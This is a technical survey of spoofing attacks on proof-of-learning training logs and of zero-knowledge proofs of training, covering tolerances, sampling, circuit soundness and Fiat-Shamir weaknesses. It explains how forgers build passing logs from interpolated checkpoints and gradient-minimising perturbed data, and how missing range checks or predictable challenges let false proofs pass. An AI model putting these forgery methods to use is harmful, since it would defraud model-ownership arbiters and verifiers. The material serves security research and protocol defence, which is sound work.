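# Spoofing attacks on proof-of-learning and their lessons for chained training proofs

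## How a training log is made and checked

Proof-of-learning is a protocol that lets the trainer of a machine-learning model show that it did the work. The trainer keeps a log during training, and a second party checks the log by repeating parts of the computation. The log contains no cryptographic proof that the steps are correct. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Later that year, Zhang and colleagues described ways to forge such logs. In 2022, the team that introduced the scheme, with one new co-author, published forgeries that required less computation.

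Proof-of-learning is meant to settle a dispute in which two parties hold the same model and each claims to have trained it, but one of them copied the file. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes, are identical in both copies, so inspecting them cannot show who did the training. But the honest party's model passed through thousands of intermediate versions during training, and a thief who took only the finished file never saw them. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, compare this with owning a car. The car's owner is the person who spent money to acquire it, and the model's owner is the party that did the computation to train it. This sense of ownership is narrower than legal title, and a training log is evidence of the effort behind it.

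A company that outsources training to many machines may also use the log to check that each one did its share correctly. In both settings, the prover is the party that claims to have done the training, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. The verifier would be a court or another trusted arbiter in an ownership dispute, and the company itself in outsourced training.

### What goes into the log

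Neural networks learn by some variant of stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a small random batch of training examples, measures the model's average error on them (the loss, L), works out the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest (the gradient, ∇L), and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ)

Wₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, and the learning rate, η, sets how far each step goes. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A run of E epochs with S steps each has E·S steps. The main experiments of Jia and colleagues ran for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total.

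A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Trainers already save checkpoints, commonly once an epoch, so that they can resume an interrupted run and pick the best version afterwards. The training log holds a checkpoint from every k steps, where k is the checkpointing interval. For every step, it also holds the indices of the examples in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings used, such as the learning rate, optimizer and loss function.

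A hash is a short string computed from a file so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same string. A published hash is a simple form of commitment, a short value that fixes data or weights so that their owner cannot change them later. Without the hashes, a dishonest prover could publish invented checkpoints and, when the verifier asked for the data, try to construct a dataset that appeared to produce them.

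When training ends, the prover encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, signs it, and publishes the result with a timestamp or in a public ledger. The encryption keeps rivals from copying the log, and the timestamp keeps them from claiming they published it first. A prover with private data can publish the hashes alone and hand over the examples only if a dispute arises, which the paper calls lazy verification.

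### How the verifier checks it

Since training is expensive, a verifier that repeated every step would pay as much as the prover did. The 2021 scheme therefore has the verifier recompute a selection:

1. The verifier decrypts the log and tests the start. Either the initial weights pass a statistical test for having come from a standard random distribution, or they come from an earlier model that has a log of its own.
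2. For each epoch, it measures the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and ranks these updates by size.
3. It takes the Q largest updates of the epoch and asks for the data behind them, which it compares with the hashes in the log.
4. For each of these it loads the earlier checkpoint, runs k training steps with the logged data and settings, and compares its own result with the later checkpoint.
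5. If the distance between the two, the reproduction error, exceeds a tolerance δ for any selected update, it rejects the log. Otherwise it accepts.

The verifier checks the largest updates because honest steps tend to be small, since a trainer who moves the weights too far overshoots, while a forger who skips work has to make up the missing distance with a large update somewhere. Jia and colleagues found that checking the top one or two updates per epoch was enough to catch the forgeries they tried. They concede in the 2021 paper that a forger who knows this rule can exploit it.

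Choosing k involves several trade-offs. The table applies the paper's formulas to its smaller test model, which has about 270,000 weights, assuming four bytes per weight and Q = 1.

| Checkpointing interval k | Checkpoints in the log | Storage | Share of training that the verifier repeats | Expected share of the dataset that it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 78,000 | about 84 GB | 0.3% | 40% |
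| 10 steps | 7,800 | about 8.4 GB | 2.6% | over 99% |
| 390 steps (one epoch) | 200 | about 0.2 GB | 100% | 100% |

Based on the reproduction errors in their paper, Jia and colleagues say that one checkpoint per epoch is enough, which adds nothing to what a trainer would normally store. But as the bottom row shows, the verifier then saves no computation, because recomputing the single update between checkpoints means redoing the whole epoch. Reducing the computation needed for checking requires a shorter interval, which makes the log larger, though storing the weights at half precision halves its size. The last column matters to anyone with confidential data, because even a sparse check over 200 epochs uses most of the examples.

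The 2021 algorithm takes k as an input when it creates the log. In *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later insisted that the verifier must set k, because a prover who controls k also influences how loose the tolerance must be.

### Where the tolerance comes from

A tolerance is necessary because training does not repeat exactly. Graphics processors and their numerical libraries introduce small differences, for instance by adding numbers in a different order, so the same step from the same weights on the same data gives slightly different results each time. Jia and colleagues model this as a random term added to every update, independent from step to step and with the same distribution. Under that assumption, they prove that the entropy of the training process, a measure of how many different paths it could have taken, grows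 in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Nobody can rerun a long training from the start and expect to reach the same weights, so the verifier works from one logged checkpoint to the next.

Their measurements support this. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training images. Then they repeated the training from the same initial weights, with the same batches in the same order, and recorded the largest reproduction error. They compared this error with the average distance between two models trained independently with the same architecture and data. The errors below are Euclidean distances, expressed as fractions of that average. The CIFAR-100 column comes from a fuller copy of the results in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021).

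| | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distance between independent runs | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Error when repeating one step | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Error when repeating the whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Whole run, with the library's deterministic mode | 0.569 | 0.816 |

After a full rerun, the copy of the CIFAR-10 model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Software settings that force deterministic arithmetic cut the reproduction error by two fifths for the smaller network but did not reduce it for the larger one. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

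The tolerance δ must be larger than the largest error an honest prover could show over k steps and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. That range is wide, and the 2021 paper gives no formula for choosing a value within it. It suggests using the average size of a few gradient updates, or that the law might prescribe acceptable values. In practice, Jia and colleagues set δ two orders of magnitude below the reference distance. For the CIFAR-10 model, this makes δ about 0.7, roughly ten times the largest error over a single step. Honest error grows with k, so a verifier who accepts a larger k must also accept a larger δ. The learning rate mattered much less. At k = 12, it had little effect on the error until the experimenters raised it to 1, where training becomes unstable.

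### What a forger has, and what a forger wants

The paper assumes a strong attacker who knows the architecture, the final weights, the loss function, the optimizer and the other settings, and who has the full training dataset and may alter it. The attacker lacks the original run's sources of randomness, which are the initial weights, the batch order, the random seeds and the hardware noise.

An attacker with these means can always train a model honestly and log the training, but gains nothing by doing so. The attack succeeds only if the attacker produces a spoof, which is a log that passes verification but takes fewer resources to make than honest training. Jia and colleagues require that, on average, verifying a log should take no more resources than training, and forging one should take at least as many as training.

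They define four kinds of spoof. In *retraining-based* spoofing, the attacker recreates the trainer's own log, checkpoint for checkpoint. In *stochastic* spoofing, the attacker finds a different log that ends at the same weights and contains only real training steps. In *structurally correct* spoofing, the log also ends at the stolen weights, but at least one step is invalid, meaning honest training could not have produced it, and the log passes because the verifier misses it. In *distillation-based* spoofing, the attacker produces a valid log for a modified model with different weights that performs about as well. The requirement on how much work a spoof takes is supposed to hold for all four.

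### Why forgery looked as expensive as training

The entropy argument is the main reason to expect retraining-based spoofing to fail. If even the trainer cannot repeat the run, an attacker without the seeds has a negligible chance of following the same training path.

For a different path to the same weights, the natural idea is to run training backwards. The attacker knows the last state and looks for a state one step earlier that would have led to it, which means solving

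Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁) = 0

for Wₜ₋₁. The unknown appears inside the gradient, and for a deep network there is no known closed solution, so the attacker has to guess, test and improve the guess numerically. Every test requires computing a gradient, and computing a gradient is what a training step consists of. Hence undoing one step costs at least as much as doing one, and undoing a whole run costs at least as much as the run. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues it cost at least ten times as much.

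The attacker could try to reduce the work by taking fewer, larger backward steps. The team tested this on LeNet5, a small digit-recognition network, going back 50 steps from a model trained for five epochs and repeating each experiment 35 times. At learning rates above 0.0001, the errors grew quickly after a few steps. On the ResNet models, the backward logs had Euclidean errors of 0.048 and 0.016 times the reference distance, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single steps. The states they reached also did not look like fresh random initial weights.

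The paper also considers attacks that work forwards, with the stolen weights as a target. An attacker can train a new model from a random start, fine-tune the stolen model for an epoch, and splice the two logs together. Both halves are valid, and only one update, the jump between them, is false. In the experiments, that jump was about as long as the reference distance and far larger than any real update, so a verifier who checked the largest update in each epoch would find it. A verifier who checked the same number of updates at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. Alternatively, the attacker can add a term to the loss that pulls the weights towards the stolen ones. However, the log has to state the loss function, and a loss function that contains the stolen model exposes the attacker.

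The backward argument is sound as far as it goes, but it applies only to an attacker who wants every step to be valid and who finds the steps by numerical root-finding. The authors state the claim as a conjecture limited to that method and say they know of no way to prove it formally. The rest of their case is a survey of strategies that failed. They treat forwards and backwards as the only realistic directions for producing an ordered series of checkpoints. This is the weak point, because an attacker may also write down a series of weights without training in either direction, then look for data and settings that get it past the check. The abstract nonetheless says that analysis and experiments show that forgery takes at least as much work as training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that includes all seven of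 the 2021 paper's authors, says that the original work offered no formal analysis of the security of its verification.

### Valid steps and first possession

Fang and colleagues also separated two goals that the 2021 scheme had treated as one. The first is to show that the steps are valid, meaning that each checkpoint follows from the one before by the stated training. The second is to establish precedence, meaning that the prover had the model or its history before any rival.

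A log can contain only valid training steps and still be worthless as evidence of who trained the model. Suppose an attacker with stolen weights found a way to build, with little compute, a path of real training steps that ends exactly at those weights. Every recomputation would succeed, because nothing in the log is false. This attack is called stochastic spoofing, and more accurate recomputation would not prevent it. Structurally correct spoofing instead gets invalid steps past an imprecise check. The practical forgeries of 2022 are of this second kind. Whether valid paths to known weights can be built with little compute is an open question in learning theory.

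The distinction also separates the two uses of the protocol. A company that outsources training knows whom it hired and when, so it mainly needs to check that the training steps are valid. An arbiter between rival claimants must also establish who did the training and when.

It also matters for large models, which rarely come out of a single run. A developer trains a base model on a broad dataset, then fine-tunes it, perhaps several times, and different companies may do different parts. A stage is a continuous piece of training with one model going in and one coming out. A stage proof is a cryptographic proof that a committed output model results from stated training steps on a committed input model and committed data. A chain is a sequence of stage proofs in which each stage's output is the next stage's input. Jia and colleagues already wanted something similar for their logs, because a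 thief who fine-tunes a stolen model for a few steps has a valid log of those steps.

The forged logs are the closest thing a chain designer has to a record of attacks on training histories. Some forgeries depend on the tolerance or on the sampling of steps, and a proof that covers every stated step removes both. Others depend on the prover's freedom to choose the data, the learning rate, the initial weights or the time of publication. A stage proof takes these as inputs, so it can be correct even when they are badly chosen.

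## What a cryptographic proof of one training stage guarantees

A stage proof guarantees only the statement that the prover proves, so a designer must first write out that statement.

### The statement

The prover publishes three commitments: C_in to the incoming model, C_data to the training data and C_out to the outgoing model. Prover and verifier agree on a training program, which ideally fixes the architecture, the loss function, the learning rate, the number of steps n, the number format and the rounding. The proof then shows that there exist weights W₀, W₁, …, Wₙ, data D, training randomness ρ and random values r₁, r₂, r₃ such that

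C_in = Com(W₀; r₁), C_data = Com(D; r₂), C_out = Com(Wₙ; r₃),

and, for every step t from 0 to n − 1,

Wₜ₊₁ = Update(Wₜ, Batch(D, ρ, t)).

Com(m; r) is a commitment to m that uses the random value r to stop outsiders from testing guesses about m. The randomness ρ determines which examples go into which batch. Everything after "there exist" is the witness, the private inputs that make the statement true. If the optimizer carries running averages of past gradients from step to step, as Adam does, W must include them as well as the weights.

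*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal statement of this kind for XGBoost, a popular method that builds a model from many decision trees. Given commitments to a model and a dataset, the prover shows that it knows a model and a dataset that open those commitments, and that running the training algorithm on the dataset produces the model. The statement has no incoming model because XGBoost starts from the data alone. A stage in the middle of a chain needs C_in because it starts from another stage's output.

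### What acceptance and rejection mean

Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness convinces the verifier, except perhaps with negligible probability. A rejected stage proof therefore means that something is wrong with the claim, the proof or the software, whereas a rejected training log may come from an honest trainer whose hardware drift exceeded the tolerance.

Soundness means that a computationally bounded prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. This guarantee is weak for a statement that begins "there exist weights, data and random values" if the commitment scheme hides its contents perfectly, as many do. For any weights, some random value r would then open the commitment to them, although nobody can find it. The statement is therefore true of almost any three commitments, so soundness rules out almost nothing.

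The verifier therefore needs knowledge soundness, under which a prover who convinces the verifier must know a witness. "Know" is defined using an extractor, an efficient algorithm that can run the prover's program, rewind it and send it new challenges. The extractor must recover a witness from any program that convinces the verifier with more than negligible probability. Commitments are also binding, so a computationally bounded prover cannot open the same commitment to two different values. Together, these properties let the verifier speak of *the* committed weights, and the rest of this section calls a statement false when those weights do not follow from the committed inputs. A chain of proofs depends on these properties because two stages that use the same commitment must refer to the same model.

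Zero knowledge protects the prover. It requires that a simulator without the witness can produce a transcript that no efficient observer can distinguish from a real one, so the verifier learns nothing from the transcript beyond the truth of the statement. The verifier benefits indirectly, because a company that would never hand over its weights or data may agree to prove something about them. But the verifier cannot inspect the data for anything odd.

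Most training proofs are also meant to be succinct, which means that the proof is short and checking it takes far less work than training.

### One step of a one-weight model

Consider a model with a single weight w that predicts w·x from an input x. With the loss ½(wx − y)², where y is the correct answer, one training step is

w′ = w − η(wx − y)x.

Proof systems compute with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so they can't represent fractions directly. Programs usually get around this with fixed-point arithmetic, multiplying every number by the same scale and dropping any digits left after the point. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which uses a power of two as the scale. With a scale of 100, which is easier to read, w = 1.57, x = 1.30, y = 1.20 and η = 0.10 become 157, 130,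 120 and 10.

Multiplying two numbers scaled by 100 gives a product scaled by 10,000, so the program has to divide by 100 after every multiplication. The prover supplies each quotient q and remainder r. The circuit, the system of equations that encodes the computation, checks that 100q + r equals the product and that r lies between 0 and 99.

| Constraint | Honest values |
|---|---|
| w·x = 100p + r₁ | 157 · 130 = 20,410 = 100 · 204 + 10 |
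| e = p − y | 84 = 204 − 120 |
| e·x = 100g + r₂ | 84 · 130 = 10,920 = 100 · 109 + 20 |
| η·g = 100u + r₃ | 10 · 109 = 1,090 = 100 · 10 + 90 |
| w′ = w − u | 147 = 157 − 10 |

The new weight is 147, which represents 1.47. If the prover has committed to 148 instead, the last row forces u = 9 and the row above it forces r₃ = 190, which fails the range check. An output of 146 forces r₃ = −10, which also fails. The prover cannot shift the discrepancy to an earlier row, because a whole number has only one quotient and remainder on division by 100. No witness fits these committed values, so the statement is false.

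In ordinary arithmetic the step gives 1.4607, so the rejected 1.46 is closer to the mathematical answer than the accepted 1.47. The proof covers a particular program with particular rounding, so the prover must match that program's output exactly. Someone who trained in floating point, as almost everyone does, and then rounded the weights would usually have no valid witness. Melissaris and colleagues therefore built a fixed-point version of XGBoost and found that its accuracy was within 1% of the standard version's on all three of their datasets. Proofs can also allow a margin for approximate arithmetic, but then someone must again choose a tolerance.

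### From one weight to a network

A step of neural-network training computes the loss in a forward pass, computes the gradient in a backward pass, and then updates the weights. Writing a row like those above for each multiplication would produce a system too large for the verifier to read. Most recent proof systems use the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about a polynomial's value at a single point.

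Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. To prove a product C = A·B, the prover treats each matrix as the values of a polynomial in many variables. Each entry of C is a sum of products of entries of A and B, so the claim about C becomes a claim about a sum of polynomial values. The two parties then remove one variable per round. The prover sends a polynomial in that variable alone, and the verifier checks it against the previous claim and fixes the variable at a random value from the field, the set of numbers that the system computes with. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false polynomial matches the correct one at the random value with probability at most d divided by the number of elements in the field. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements. After the last round, the verifier needs only the values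 of A, B and C at one random point, which it checks against commitments or against the claims for neighbouring layers. The GKR protocol (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum) links such reductions from the output of a computation back to its input, so the prover need not commit to the values in between.

Functions such as the exponential can't be reduced to a few additions and multiplications, so the prover uses a lookup argument, which shows that every input-output pair appears in a public table. Liao and colleagues use tables with 2¹⁶ entries. For softmax, the function that turns a row of scores into proportions, they split each exponent into five digits, look up the exponential of each digit and multiply the results. For SwiGLU, an activation function in the LLaMA language models, they prove that the input was rounded correctly, that the rounding error is within the permitted range and that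 the output matches the table. The rounded table becomes the definition of the function, and the proof is exact with respect to that definition.

These techniques prove a single step. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) notes that if the prover sends one proof per step, the total proof size grows linearly with the number of training rounds. Recursion avoids this growth. At step t, the prover shows that the new update is correct and that it has checked a valid proof for steps 1 to t − 1. The new proof replaces the old one, so checking the last proof indirectly checks all the earlier ones.

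*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combines steps another way, by aggregating the proofs for different layers and steps without following their order. The trainer already has all the intermediate values when proving begins, so the proof for step 500 need not wait for the proof for step 499. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that this makes the circuit shallower by a factor proportional to the number of layers times the number of steps. Recursion suits a trainer who wants a valid proof after every step and does not know in advance when training will stop.

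### What the proofs cost

Early systems handled very small models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) presents a proof of training for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights. The prover took close to an hour for a phase that depends on the data, and just under ten minutes after that.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) brought recursive proofs to deep networks with a system called Kaizen. Kaizen combines a GKR-style proof for each gradient step with a recursive scheme that merges the polynomial commitments of successive steps, because checking these commitments is a computationally heavy part of recursion. After each step, the prover publishes a commitment to the current weights and a proof covering all the steps so far. With batches of 16 images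 on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, the prover took 15 minutes per step, which is 24 times faster than generic recursive proofs. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of how many steps came before.

Proving is much more demanding than verifying. Jia and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 78,000 steps. At 15 minutes per step, proving that many steps on one such prover would take more than two years. The networks and batch sizes differ, so this figure only indicates the scale.

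*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) cut the time per step to 70 seconds for a recurrent network with 12 million weights that processes text character by character. It proves all of backpropagation through time, the method for computing gradients in such networks, and uses lookups for softmax and the activation function tanh. Its proofs are 165 kilobytes, smaller than Kaizen's. At that rate, the same 78,000 steps would take about two months.

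Work on language models has focused on fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them, which leaves far fewer weights to update. Liao and colleagues prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each step they measure uses a single training example. They report commitment time separately from proving time, and producing the commitments takes longer.

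| System | Model | Time per proved step | Size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 15 minutes (16 images) | 1.63 MB for all steps | 0.13 s for all steps |
| SUMMER, Li and Fan | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 s | 165 kB for all steps | 0.02 s for all steps |
| zkLoRA, Liao and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion weights | 122 s, plus 156 s for commitments (one example) | 136 MB of commitments per step | 1.9 s per step |
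| zkLoRA, Liao and colleagues | OPT, 13 billion weights | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments (one example) | 233 MB of commitments per step | 3.7 s per step |

The zkLoRA figures look surprisingly good beside Kaizen's, given models a thousand times larger, but the protocol achieves less because it outputs a set of proofs covering all the steps instead of folding them into one. For 1,000 steps on the 13-billion-weight model, the table implies about nine days of proving, an hour of verification and 233 gigabytes of commitments, unless the prover can reuse some commitments from step to step. A batch of more than one example would presumably add to the work.

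Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim for the same kind of fine-tuning in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. They describe succinct proofs that a released model was trained from a public initialisation on a committed dataset, using a declared training program, and say the approach is feasible today for real fine-tuning pipelines. A public initialisation suits the first stage of a chain because the verifier can recompute C_in from a file that anyone can download.

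Some computations can be proved without repeating them, and XGBoost training is an example. Melissaris and colleagues take the finished trees as given, run the data through them, and check that each split was the best available and that each leaf has the right value. The checks on different trees can run in parallel, even though training builds the trees one after another. Gradient descent has no comparable shortcut for proving the statement above, because the training steps cannot be recovered from the final weights alone.

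### Proofs about the finished model

Some recent systems require less computation because they prove a different statement. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is described in its title as an efficient zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but it proves the loss of a finished model and does not verify any training step. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Because the auditor chooses the sequences after the commitment, the trainer cannot tune the model to them.

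Liang and colleagues report that, for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and sequences of 512 tokens (pieces of words), proving takes 41 to 59 seconds and committing to the weights takes 138 to 206 seconds. The proofs are 17 to 20 mebibytes, and verification takes under half a second. At 13 billion weights, proving takes 131 seconds. They measured individual operations on synthetic data of the right dimensions and added up the results, so these totals are estimates for the operations covered, not timings of a complete proof. The proof uses fixed-point copies of the weights, and lookup tables for softmax, normalisation and the activation functions.

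The computation needed for the proof does not grow with the length of training because the statement being proved does not cover training. Liang and colleagues state that the protocol does not bind the backward pass and that the certificate should not be read as a guarantee of provenance. Someone who stole the model could produce the same certificate as its trainer. The certificate can supplement a chain of training proofs, for instance by showing that a fine-tuned model reaches a promised score, but it cannot serve as one of the stage proofs. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also moves away from verifying the whole training process and uses closeness to the optimum as its criterion. Anyone offered a "proof of training" should ask exactly what relation it proves before looking at the timings.

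### What a true statement leaves open

The proof shows that suitable data and randomness exist and that the prover knows them, but not how the prover obtained them. The prover may choose anything the training program leaves open, including with a particular result in mind.

For example, suppose the prover in the one-weight model wants the step to end at exactly 2.00, perhaps because a stolen model has that weight. It keeps the other numbers as they were and sets the correct answer y to 5.29. The program then moves the weight from 157 to 200, every range check passes, and the proof is sound. A large network is harder to steer than a single weight, but not because of soundness. The prover can also choose the learning rate if the program does not fix it.

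zkLoRA leaves several such choices to the prover. Its protocol lists the random initialisation of the small matrices as an input and the drawing of each batch as something the prover does, and attaches proofs only to the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. A verifier who wants random batches has to add that requirement to the statement, for example by deriving ρ from a value that the prover could not control.

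*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for verified computation in general. A certificate can show that an output came from running a given program on a given input, and other tools can show that the input came from a particular website, but neither shows that the website's information was correct. Similarly, a proof of a training stage does not show whether the data are what the trainer says they are or where the incoming weights came from.

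The proof also doesn't establish when it was made or who made it. The statement contains no date, so a proof made today about a model from last year looks the same as one made last year. The maker of a proof must have known the witness, but anyone can pass on a copy of the finished proof.

### When the circuit omits a check

Soundness guarantees that the prover knows values that satisfy the circuit. If the circuit is missing an equation or a range check, values that do not describe honest training may also satisfy it, and the proof system will certify them.

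In the one-weight example, removing the range check on r₃ is enough to break the proof. The prover can pick any output weight, compute the u that weight requires, and set r₃ to the remaining difference. The honest result is 147, but 100 would also pass, with u = 57 and r₃ = −4,610.

Checking the remainder's range is not enough if the circuit leaves u unbounded, because the equations hold only modulo a prime. If the prime is 100,003, far smaller than any real system would use, then u = −990 and r₃ = 87 make the right-hand side of the fourth row −98,913. Adding 100,003 gives the required 1,090. The remainder is in its permitted range, but the new weight is 1,147, which represents 11.47 instead of 1.47. Requiring u to lie between −499 and 499 prevents this. Melissaris and colleagues identify this kind of deliberate overflow as a threat to machine-learning proofs in general and report soundness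 gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference. Their protocol adds range checks across the whole training trace, with separate safeguards for comparison, division and truncation.

Such mistakes have caused losses outside machine learning. Xue and colleagues note that circuits with missing constraints have let attackers forge transactions in deployed systems. The victim is unlikely to notice, because the verifier receives only the forged proof, and that proof passes verification.

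Range checks also require a lot of computation, which gives engineers a reason to remove them. Many are redundant because software that compiles a network into a circuit adds a full set of checks to every operation, even where the next operation already enforces a tighter limit on the same value. Xue and colleagues call a removal safe if the remaining constraints logically imply the removed ones, so that the smaller circuit accepts no witness that the original would have rejected.

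Testing checks one at a time does not show that they can be removed together. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10, with x and y each between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant if the other remains, because the sum then forces both numbers into range. If both checks are removed, x = −5 and y = 15 would pass. The tool by Xue and colleagues records which constraints support each conclusion about a value, and it removes a check only when it can still derive the same limits from the remaining constraints without circular reasoning.

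On circuits from two widely used frameworks, ezkl and zkml, the tool removed an average of 25.5% of the constraints and up to 48.7%. Proving time fell by an average of 33.4% and by up to 72.8%. All these circuits were for inference, which means running a finished model. Training circuits contain the same rescaling and lookup checks in both the forward and backward passes, so similar savings seem likely, though the experiments did not include training circuits. But the method compares the smaller circuit with the original, so any check missing from the original is also missing from the smaller one.

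### When the prover can predict the challenges

In the sumcheck protocol, the verifier must pick each random value, or challenge, after the prover has sent its polynomial. A prover who knew the value beforehand could build a false polynomial that gives the correct result at that point. Most applications, however, need a proof that anyone can check later without talking to the prover. The Fiat-Shamir transform provides one by computing each challenge as a hash of the messages so far. Liao and colleagues use it in zkLoRA.

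Security proofs for the Fiat-Shamir transform usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal source of unpredictable answers. But a real hash function is a short program that a circuit can run. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov exploited this in an attack presented at CRYPTO 2025. Roughly, the attacker designs a computation that computes its own future challenge, then arranges its values so that a wrong output looks correct at that challenge. The attack applies to a natural class of GKR-based protocols, some of them in practical use, and works whichever hash function the designer chooses. They also showed that an attacker can rewrite any circuit into one that computes the same function but admits a false proof. A verifier must therefore know the exact circuit, not just the function it computes.

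Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, a post on the Vac research forum, lists the conditions that make the attack possible: the proof system handles general-purpose computations, GKR does not require a commitment to the intermediate values, and the witness has room for a commitment or a hash. It leaves open how severe the attack is for other systems. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) describes the situations involved as "still highly contrived", but states that the result rules out any general proof that the transform is secure.

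A year later, *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to protocols in which software generates the equations from a program. It showed that variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable when the attacker writes the program, so avoiding GKR is not a sufficient defence. The common weakness is that a cheating prover can prepare an accepting transcript before the statement is fixed. Fenzi also proved that a simple countermeasure works for this class, which is to make the first challenge a hash of the generated equations, not just of the program that generates them.

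Both attacks need someone hostile to shape the computation. They do not carry over directly to a stage proof for a standard training program when the verifier or a public standard has fixed the circuit, because the prover cannot shape the computation. A system that lets each prover submit its own training code, with custom loss functions or optimizers, is much closer to the situation Fenzi describes. Recursive systems also need particular care, because a circuit that checks an earlier proof normally has to compute the Fiat-Shamir hash, and the usual security proofs do not cover a random oracle that runs inside a circuit.

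The numerical error bounds do not reflect any of this. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for their protocol, or roughly a one in 10³⁸ chance that a false value passes. That figure assumes that the hash behaves like a random oracle and that the circuit contains every necessary constraint. An auditor of a stage proof will usually learn more from the compiled circuit and the list of inputs to the first hash than from the error bound.

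## Recomputing a step within an error tolerance

Hardware noise prevents a verifier from reproducing training steps exactly, so the verifier must accept any reproduction error up to the tolerance δ, whereas a stage proof enforces exact equality. The 2021 scheme uses one δ for the whole run, and a forger can exploit this with checkpoints that did not come from training.

Let g be the logged update, meaning the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints, and let g′ be the update that the verifier gets by running the k steps from the earlier checkpoint. The reproduction error is the length of g − g′, and the triangle inequality limits it:

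‖g − g′‖ ≤ ‖g‖ + ‖g′‖.

Honest updates are usually much longer than δ, so g and g′ can agree to within δ only if they point in almost the same direction. But if their lengths add up to less than δ, the check passes regardless of their directions or the data. A forger therefore needs checkpoints that lie close together and recorded steps that hardly move the weights.

### Data that barely move the model

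Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, get such steps by modifying the training data, which the 2021 scheme allows. In their Attack II, the forger picks random-looking initial weights that lie unusually close to the stolen ones, then takes evenly spaced points on the line between the two as the interpolated checkpoints. With enough checkpoints, neighbouring ones are less than δ apart.

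The forger then takes a batch of real images X with labels y, adds noise R, and adjusts R numerically to minimise

‖∇L(X + R, y)‖ + ‖R‖.

The first term makes the gradient small, so the batch hardly moves the weights, and the second keeps the changes to the images small. The adjustment stops once a training step on the altered batch moves the weights by less than γ, a limit far below δ. After k such steps, the verifier's copy is at most kγ from where it started, and the next logged checkpoint is one interpolation interval from that same starting point. The log passes if these two distances add up to less than δ.

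Attack II makes small changes to images so that the model fits them almost perfectly and has almost nothing to learn from them. Adversarial examples also use small, deliberate changes, but normally to make a model err. On CIFAR-10, ten rounds of adjustment cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12, while the doctored images still looked the same as the originals. Attack II works better than Attack I because gradient methods are good at lowering a loss, whereas Attack I needs a single doctored batch to move the model all the way to the stolen weights.

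Zhang and colleagues count one gradient computation for a training step and three for each round of adjustment, so ten rounds and the step itself make 31 per forged step. The honest run takes 78,000. Forging therefore saves work if the log has fewer than 78,000 / 31, or about 2,516, steps. Each forged step takes far more work than a real one, and the whole saving comes from making the log shorter. (The caption of their table gives 20 rounds for the same measurement. That would lower the limit to about 1,280 steps.)

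Attack III reduces the work by adjusting all k batches of an interval together, using gradients at the interval's first checkpoint. The count is then 31 per interval instead of 31 per step. The verifier still runs the batches one at a time, and the weights shift slightly between them, so its gradients differ from the forger's. Zhang and colleagues show that this adds at most

η²αβ(k − 1)(k − 2)/2

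to the reproduction error, where α and β are upper limits on the first and second derivatives of the loss. With k = 100 and the average values they measured, 0.03 and 0.025, this comes to about 3.6η², or 0.036 at a learning rate of 0.1. But averages are not upper limits, so the figure is only a guide. The count of 31 is also generous, since a gradient over 100 batches processes 100 times as many images as a gradient over one. In the experiments the 100 batches did not fit into memory together, and the savings were smaller than the formula suggests.

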